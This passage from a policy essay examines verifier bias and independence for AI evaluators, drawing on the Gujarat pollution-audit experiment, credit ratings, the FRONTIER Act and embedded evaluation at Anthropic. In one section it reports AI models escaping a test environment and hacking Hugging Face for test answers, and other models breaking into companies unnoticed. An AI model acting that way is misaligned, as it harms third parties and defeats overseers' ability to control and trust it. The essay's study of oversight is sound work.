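Other experiments also suggest that people become more aggressive towards those they see as biased. In research Pronin describes, participants who read that suicide terrorists' decisions were biased were more inclined to favour bombing and ground strikes, while those who read that the decisions were objective were more inclined to favour negotiation. In a commons dilemma, where each player gains by taking more of a shared resource but all lose if everyone does, players who focused on how self-interest might bias the others took more for themselves.

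Kennedy and Pronin's own experiments do not appear to have been directly replicated, and none of this work involved an inspectorate. Still, a spiral could develop. Suppose B thinks a finding is unfair and restricts the auditor's access. The auditor now has less evidence, so it adds more caveats to its next report and publicly complains of obstruction. B takes the complaint as confirmation that the auditor is hostile, while A takes the restriction as a sign that B is hiding something. Both conclusions are plausible, even though the dispute could have begun with an honest mistake.

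It may be possible to interrupt this spiral. Pronin reports that partisans in the affirmative action debate became more interested in negotiating when they saw their opponents' real answers rather than guessing them. In one set of experiments, teaching people how little introspection reveals also eliminated the blind spot, but Pronin left open whether those people then corrected their biases.

### Correct, mistaken and tactical charges

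A charge of bias may be correct, sincere but mistaken, or tactical, made to escape an unwelcome finding. A tactical charge can also be correct, because its truth depends on the verifier and not on the accuser's motive. In the 1990s, Iraq accused United Nations weapons inspectors of spying for the United States. It had strong reasons to want the inspectors gone, but the accusation was partly true.

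Suppose an outsider has read the auditor's finding against B and thinks there is a 10% chance that the auditor is hostile. B then calls the auditor biased. If B would have said this about any adverse finding, its complaint is not evidence either way, and the outsider's estimate should stay at 10%. People who expose an accuser's motive often wrongly treat the verifier as cleared.

B may also offer evidence, such as a document showing that the auditor owns shares in A. The shares are a conflict of interest regardless of why B looked for them. An inspected party that wants to discredit a verifier has a strong incentive to search for real faults, and it has watched the verifier at work. B's motive matters mainly when outsiders have to take its word, for example about a private conversation with an auditor.

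Tactical accusations of bias are tempting because they can do damage without any evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT for three rounds about a misconception they held on economic policy. Some participants read a short message indicating that the chatbot was biased against their party, and the chatbot persuaded them less than it persuaded a control group. A company that wants its customers to disregard an audit might well try the same thing, though the study tested a chatbot arguing about economics, not an inspector.

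Parties often accuse a verifier's staff of holding strong convictions. Such convictions are a conflict of interest as defined earlier, but they do not prove that the staff's findings are slanted. Temple Law School describes an experiment with 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. Like the public, the judges were divided along cultural lines on climate change and marijuana legalisation. But when both groups worked on problems of statutory interpretation, cultural values affected only the public's answers. They also had no effect on the answers of 217 lawyers, while 284 law students were almost as biased as the public.

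Professional training and experience may therefore keep convictions out of a technical judgment. AI evaluators may not have this protection yet, because their field is new and has few common standards. The experiment also tested the effect of cultural values, so we can't conclude from it that judges would be as impartial if one of the parties paid them.

### How an outsider can test a charge

Asking neutral people whether a verifier seems fair is not a reliable test. In the Beirut study, neutral students rated the coverage 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli rating than to the pro-Arab one. Vallone and colleagues reject this as support for the pro-Israeli complaint, because the similarity came from neutral students who knew little about the conflict. Better informed neutral students gave ratings about midway between the two sides. American students who called themselves neutral may also have leaned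 towards Israel without realising it. Four other tests depend less on impressions and could apply equally to AI evaluators such as METR, to LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, or to nuclear inspectors in Iran.

Counting adverse reports is not enough to show that a verifier is biased, because some companies break the rules more often than others. Suppose company A breaks them in 40% of cases and company B in 10%. An impartial auditor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly reports a violation in 10% of compliant cases will report violations by A in 42% of cases and by B in 18%. An outsider has to look instead at whether the reports that later proved wrong tend to favour one party. If ten errors have come to light and eight favoured B, an honest auditor that errs equally often in each direction would produce a result at least that favourable to B about 5% of the time. But many honest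 auditors err more often in one direction. One that misses many violations will wrongly clear companies of all kinds, so it is better to compare an auditor's error rates for different parties. This test can miss bias in what the verifier chooses to examine. It also misses errors that nobody discovers, and a captured auditor's false reassurances may be especially likely to stay hidden.

**Has it ruled against its supposed friends?** A single serious finding against B shows that B had not completely captured the auditor at the time, but it does not rule out partial bias. An auditor might overlook half of the violations by B that it would report in anyone else, so that its hit rate for B is 0.45. It would still report four or five of every ten violations by B, and would look quite independent. Yet if A initially put the chance that B was cheating at 20%, a clean report from this auditor would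 lower it only to 13%, which is above A's 10% limit. A verifier can also build a reputation for toughness by criticising its friends over trivial matters, or lose its independence later when its funding changes. If B has never broken the rules, the auditor has had no opportunity to pass this test.

Another team can test a verifier's finding directly by trying to reproduce it, and success can show that a biased verifier's report is correct. This works best when the second team has different funders, uses different methods and gathers its own evidence. If both teams rely on the same false records from the developer, both will be wrong. Reproduction also does not reveal whether the original verifier chose easy tests, since anyone can reproduce a good score on an easy test. A failure to reproduce the result does not prove it was wrong, because the developer may have changed the model in the meantime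 or given the second team less access.

An accusation of bias deserves more weight if the accuser made it before knowing the result, because disappointment with the result cannot explain it. The low scorers in the social intelligence experiment rejected the test after hearing their scores, which the researchers had made up. A party that accepts an auditor and its methods, then condemns them when the finding goes against it, may be doing the same thing. But a shrewd party can object to every verifier in advance, in case the finding is unfavorable. Late objections can also be right. Some faults become visible only when the verifier publishes its methods, and a company may not learn until years later that its auditor was negotiating for a job with a rival.

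## Does it matter who chooses and pays the verifier?

Developer A distrusted a correct report because the auditor got most of its income from B, the company it was auditing. Many auditors are in this position, because factories, food producers and sellers of carbon offsets usually choose and pay the firms that certify them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market that worked differently. They tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and their results are the strongest evidence on the question.

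### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme the researchers studied, each plant hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, samples the plant's emissions and reports to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams must requalify every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor for filing false reports.

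But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a full audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

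The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For 240 of them the system stayed as it was. For the other 233, the researchers made three changes in 2009 and a fourth in 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
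- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose figures came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The figures below are derived from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
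| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average pollution about six months after the last audit, compared with the average re-check | 0.08 standard deviations higher | 0.14 standard deviations lower |

If auditors rarely reported false violations, these figures imply that they caught about 35% of real ones under the old system and 86% under the new one. In the earlier example, A initially put the chance that B was cheating at 20% and would tolerate at most 10%. A clean report would lower A's estimate only to 14% under the old system, but to about 3% under the new one.

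The false readings clustered below the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that 73% of plants were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

The reform changed how the same firms reported, rather than attracting more honest auditors. Nine firms in the first year and fifteen in the second audited plants under both systems, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the reformed system. Someone who judged the reports by the honesty of each firm would have missed most of the difference.

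Plants also responded by polluting less. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others, with most of the reduction in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on moderate offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

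A second experiment in the same state suggests that those penalties matter. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes doubling government inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty.

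### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot settle this question because every treated plant got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if they were paid from a central pool. If auditors were paid more but not re-checked, they could pocket the extra money or take side payments. Auditors the plant had not chosen would still skip the measurements if the fee did not cover them.

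There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the re-checks. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to existing trends, just when the bonus began. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after one of their clients there was re-checked, but the researchers call that evidence tentative.

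So the experiment supports changing the whole arrangement, but offers little evidence that changing only who pays the auditor would be enough. It also casts doubt on two popular safeguards, compulsory rotation and the power to strike off dishonest auditors. Gujarat already had both, but auditors still falsely reported more than a quarter of readings as compliant, and the threat of being struck off is weak if nobody checks their work.

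### Credit ratings

Credit ratings offer a better test of the effect of payment alone. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and until the 1970s investors paid them. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) did not follow until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

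S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit. Higher ratings aren't necessarily worse, and issuers may have given S&P better information once they became its customers, but that doesn't obviously explain why only these bonds were rated higher. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern when they compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings of the same companies was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

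In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to take payment upfront, so an issuer pays even if it dislikes the rating. But the issuer can take its next bond to another agency, so agencies still have a reason to please issuers.

### Enron and the audit oversight board

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse in 2001 destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

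Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It also limited the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this requirement.

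Public companies therefore still hire and pay their auditors, under closer supervision. This arrangement resembles Gujarat's re-checks, but without the random assignment or central pool. It is hard to say how much the closer supervision helped, because Congress changed several rules at once for public companies in general, leaving no comparison group.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

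Outside evaluation of AI developers has no standard source of funding. Anthropic pays Accenture for its embedded evaluators, while METR relies on donations. Several American bills would create independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify developers. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July.

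Under the bill, a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the model's potential to contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

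A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. It would also have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and regulations would require it to report where its money comes from.

The developer would then pick its own IVO, because the bill neither assigns IVOs nor sets their fees. The bill forbids a developer to make the annual auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, but it has no such rule for IVOs. The Under Secretary could presumably add one by regulation. Even then, a developer could replace an IVO whose reports it disliked, just as a bond issuer can change rating agencies.

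Other parts of the bill would make it harder for a developer to benefit from a friendly IVO:

- The IVO would report at least every six months, and would send each report to the Under Secretary at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not bury it.
- If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
- The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a finding. This is the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks, but it is optional, and the bill does not require a different IVO to carry it out.

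The main penalty for a bad IVO would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, praises this rule because it ties a verifier's licence to how well its work holds up in practice. But catastrophes are rare, and an IVO could approve inadequate safeguards for years before anything went wrong. Without regular re-checks, the Under Secretary might know as little about IVOs as Gujarat's regulator knew about its auditors.

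An IVO would also face little legal liability. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only over deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, but it means that the IVO would stand to lose much less from a catastrophe than the public would.

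The bill had not passed by early December 2026. In November, Trahan outlined a revision that mainly concerned the bill's effect on state laws. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the next one, where Broadband Breakfast expects the debate to continue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers.

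### IVOs in the states

State versions have relied more on rewards. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes California's SB 813, which would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. Fathom backed the bill, which failed in the 2026 session.

Of the states AI Frontiers discusses, only Connecticut has enacted an IVO scheme. Its broad AI law, SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed this year, sets up a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help a company defend itself in court but won't shield it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

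Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs an IVO to obey the law, whereas SB 813 would have let it buy a certificate with direct legal value. That reward gives a developer more reason to look for whichever verifier will grant the certificate most easily. Connecticut's weaker protection reduces this incentive, but also gives companies less reason to take part.

### The case for competing verifiers

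The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must pay for oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has proposed a version he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. According to AI Frontiers, they argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They also argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition gives them a reason to improve their methods.

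Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that the public now depends on companies to report their own failures. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to get the test answers. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three companies months earlier without anyone noticing. Freedman and Hadfield point out that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had not reported them. They also expect a market for IVOs to draw expertise out of the AI companies, which now have most of it.

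Freedman runs Fathom, so he has a stake in the proposal. The argument for outside access is still strong, but the argument from competition depends on what customers want. Between 34 and 42 audit firms operated in Gujarat during the experiment, and they competed by charging less than an honest audit would have cost. IVOs would at least have to submit their methods to a regulator in advance, and a customer that needs to convince sceptical outsiders might choose a strict IVO. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

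Probably only a handful of companies would meet the bill's $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds, so an IVO would also have few potential customers and might lose a large part of its income if one left. A suspected that the auditor depended on B in this way. A plant in Gujarat had much less power over its auditor, because an audit team could take up to 15 clients.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers favours requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to cover the losses with its own capital, while an IVO that makes the same mistake may keep its client. LawAI, a legal research institute, draws a comparison with fire insurance. Making a house fire-resistant also protects the houses around it, but the owner has too little reason to pay for that wider benefit. An insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood gains more from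 each improvement, so it has more reason to encourage it.

The insurer must first be able to see the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot tell which models their customers run, how customers govern them or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the kind of verification that would have let insurers discipline customers over their security. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

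These problems mostly concern insuring businesses that use AI, but an insurer would find a frontier developer's internal models at least as hard to assess. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers need independent verification before they can price catastrophic risk. If they are right, compulsory insurance would not replace verifiers. It could still improve verifiers' incentives if insurers chose and paid them, since an insurer loses money when a clean report is wrong.

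However, an insurer's losses are limited. Once a disaster has used up the policy or bankrupted the insurer, further damage costs it nothing, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Insurance would also do little to protect a rival developer. If B secretly trains a larger model than it agreed to and takes A's market, nobody has a claim on B's liability policy, so B's insurer has no reason to look for the training run.

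### A pooled fund

The proposal closest to the Gujarat reform comes from Koivula and Tlaie. They want the leading AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. The most demanding kind of frontier audit might cost less than that, at several million dollars a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

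The fund would largely address A's original suspicion, because B could no longer reward or dismiss its own auditor and A would pay part of the bill. It would do less for the public, because all the contributors would benefit from lenient standards for the industry as a whole. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, should bring the founders together and provide the initial money. Contributions would be voluntary, so a company that objected to a finding could stop paying, and several acting together could close the fund.

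Compulsory contributions would remove that threat. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of a public register. Congress could extend those fees to pay the IVOs and let the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers. The developers' leverage would then pass to the government, which would suit the American public better than it would suit a foreign state that had to rely on the same reports.

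Parts of the Gujarat reform would be hard to copy. There may be too few qualified IVOs for random assignment to make much difference, and each would need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for such complex clients. An accuracy bonus requires a correct answer to compare with the auditor's. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney again, and a second team can rerun a test on the same model, but there is no agreed way to determine whether a developer's catastrophic risk is acceptable.

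## What do AI evaluators depend on developers for?

METR takes no payment from AI companies, so B could not punish it by withholding a fee. But METR cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer provides it, and no American or European law yet requires developers to give access to outside evaluators. Even if a common fund paid every evaluator, they would still need access, time and cooperation from the company, and would probably still hire its former employees.

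### Access and time

Before OpenAI released its Astra model, SecureBio tested what the model could do in biology. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days, according to a disclosure that NPR describes. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately received only four days. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that evaluators wrote for themselves.

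Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power, which lets them "almost dictate terms". He thinks the balance of power will change only if the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

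An evaluator short on time misses more problems, and in the earlier example a low hit rate weakened a clean report as much as a fairly serious suspicion of bias did. SecureBio at least published how many days it had, so readers can allow for the short time when they weigh its findings.

Evaluators also depend on the company for records. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators noticed gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually got, but if they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from a less complete record. Investigators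 who knew less about how such systems work might not have noticed the gaps.

### Goodwill

In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of developers' products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

OpenAI, for example, redacted nonpublic information from the Hugging Face report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, although they said nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. They worried that a developer might not invite outsiders in after the next serious incident, and they acknowledged that this worry shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

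There is a good public-interest case for that kind of caution, because a harsh report that ended outside investigations could leave everyone knowing less. But, much like Kydd's pure peacemaker, an evaluator that cares a great deal about being invited back has a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody at the company asks it to.

Suppose the auditor in the earlier example is honest, but words a third of its adverse findings so gently that A takes them for clean reports. Its effective hit rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and its false-alarm rate from 0.1 to about 0.07. A clean report then leaves A with a 9.7% chance that B is cheating, just within its limit, compared with 2.7% if the auditor had been blunt. (The one-third is invented. Nobody has measured how often AI evaluators soften a finding.)

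METR and Redwood were evidently not captured by OpenAI, since they stood by a report that embarrassed it. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, credits the outside investigators with revealing the scale of the incident. Their admission that some sentences would otherwise have been harsher is also more useful to someone relying on the report than silence would have been, but it doesn't identify those sentences.

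### Money

METR's income comes from donations, apart from a small amount from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small units of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models, so free tokens are a payment in kind. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would make much of METR's work more expensive, including work that has nothing to do with that developer. This gives the developer some power over METR, but less than an audit fee would, because METR could ask its donors to make up the difference.

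Refusing company money also raises the question of whether donors influence the evaluator, since they may have their own interests in AI companies. Critics have already accused METR of bias on these grounds. Outsiders would find it hard to check this accusation themselves, since METR may not publish everything relevant. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy under which staff sort information, including information about funding and relationships with AI companies, into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. An organisation that holds several rivals' secrets must keep some information secret, but this leaves relying parties dependent on what METR chooses to disclose.

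### Offices, friendships and jobs

METR works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies. It has disclosed that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, which NPR describes as recent, METR weighs "required skills and potential bias" when deciding who works on what. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports.

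People also move between evaluators and developers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives three examples:

- One of the evaluators on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI.
- A researcher who had been a consultant to OpenAI, and a contributor to its safety documentation for the model GPT-4o, later co-wrote a report by Transluce that evaluated GPT-4o.

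Talks about future jobs are the most worrying of the three, because an evaluator who hopes to join a company has an obvious reason to please it, and the company knows this during the evaluation. A former employee may be fond of the company or resent it, and a reader can't easily tell which.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

These examples come from a critique of AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, published AEF-1. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

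An evaluator that follows AEF-1 publishes answers to a list of questions about the conditions of its work and its conflicts of interest. The developer must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including shareholdings, and state whether any of its staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

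Bak-Coleman mainly objects that the employment question covers only simultaneous jobs. An evaluator who left the company last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has a job offer can truthfully answer "no", and METR did answer "no" in the assessment that involved the job talks. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period, such as the previous 48 months at the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

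AEF-1 prohibits the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly prohibit a competitor from doing so. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In November 2026, Goodfire agreed to assess OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would let it continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. But OpenAI might reasonably ask whether a critical report had benefited one of Goodfire's shareholders, just as A wondered about an auditor that depended on B.

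Bak-Coleman also finds that AEF-1 is lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to hold stakes in AI companies that the evaluator does not disclose. AEF-1 also cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

The first of these gaps would be easy to close by adding questions about the past few years and any job talks. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which an evaluator could take to cover a pending job offer, although the checklist has no question about one. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own assessment, so METR did tell its readers about the conflict, but a reader who looked only at the checklist answer would have missed it.

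Evaluators' hope of future access is much harder to deal with. It comes from the developer's right to choose its evaluators, so evaluators can't remove it by rewriting their own standard.

Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". The critique documents conflicts of interest and missing disclosures, but identifies no case in which an evaluator changed or suppressed a finding to please a company.

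### Can evaluators have both expertise and distance?

Defenders of these ties usually argue that few people without them could do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means that "their careers have crossed" with those of the people they assess. The Hugging Face investigation supports this, because the investigators had to know enough to notice that transcripts were missing.

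Greater skill can make up for some risk of capture, as in A's earlier choice between two auditors, but this justifies some ties better than others. An individual evaluator may need to have worked at a frontier developer to understand how it trains models, but does not need to be negotiating for a job there during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman points to a compromise from medicine. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines, panel members with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor of the company whose product is under discussion, may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluation organisation could similarly let a developer's former employees explain the developer's systems to the team while others write the conclusions.

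Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too. Their income would depend less on repeat invitations from developers than that of specialist evaluators, but they would need the same access.

### What the open letter asks of companies

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies endorsed embedded evaluation, which could solve the problems of limited time and incomplete records. It could also make evaluators more dependent on the company, which would provide their desks, computers and daily contacts.

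More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose its conflicts.
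2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and the company should redact only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security, within a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding they can rely on even if they reach such conclusions.
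5. Evaluators should see what senior employees see when doing comparable risk assessments, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data, and should be able to talk to staff candidly and one-on-one.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They also include people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, whose organisations stand to benefit if companies accept these terms. That is a reason to check whether the conditions are stricter than relying parties need, but most of them match what A would want. The fourth condition addresses the fear of losing future work, which AEF-1 does not. But the signatories could not enforce it, and they called for companies and lawmakers to standardise and codify such terms.

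### Accenture and METR inside Anthropic

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent. It thinks long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

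In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic also set up a joint business group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to corporate customers, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. This relationship appears to breach the letter's first condition. NPR found that neither company acknowledged the potential conflict in its press release about the evaluation work.

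Pooled funding would remove only part of this dependence. Accenture would no longer depend on Anthropic for its evaluation fee, but a damaging finding about Claude would still hurt a product that Accenture's consultants help to sell. Faculty might be able to work independently of the rest of Accenture, but a rival of Anthropic would need to see how it did so.

When Anthropic announced the partnership, it had not settled what embedded evaluators could publish. Reuters reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Existing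 contracts can already forbid evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

By 15 October, Anthropic had become more accommodating and had announced three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

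Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). If METR reports that Anthropic redacted something important without good reason, parties relying on the report can treat the rest of it with more suspicion.

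METR's embedded team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic is generally willing to share details when there is a strong enough reason. It has also separated the team from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. One idea in the earlier talks was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would have protected secrets but tied each evaluator to a single developer.

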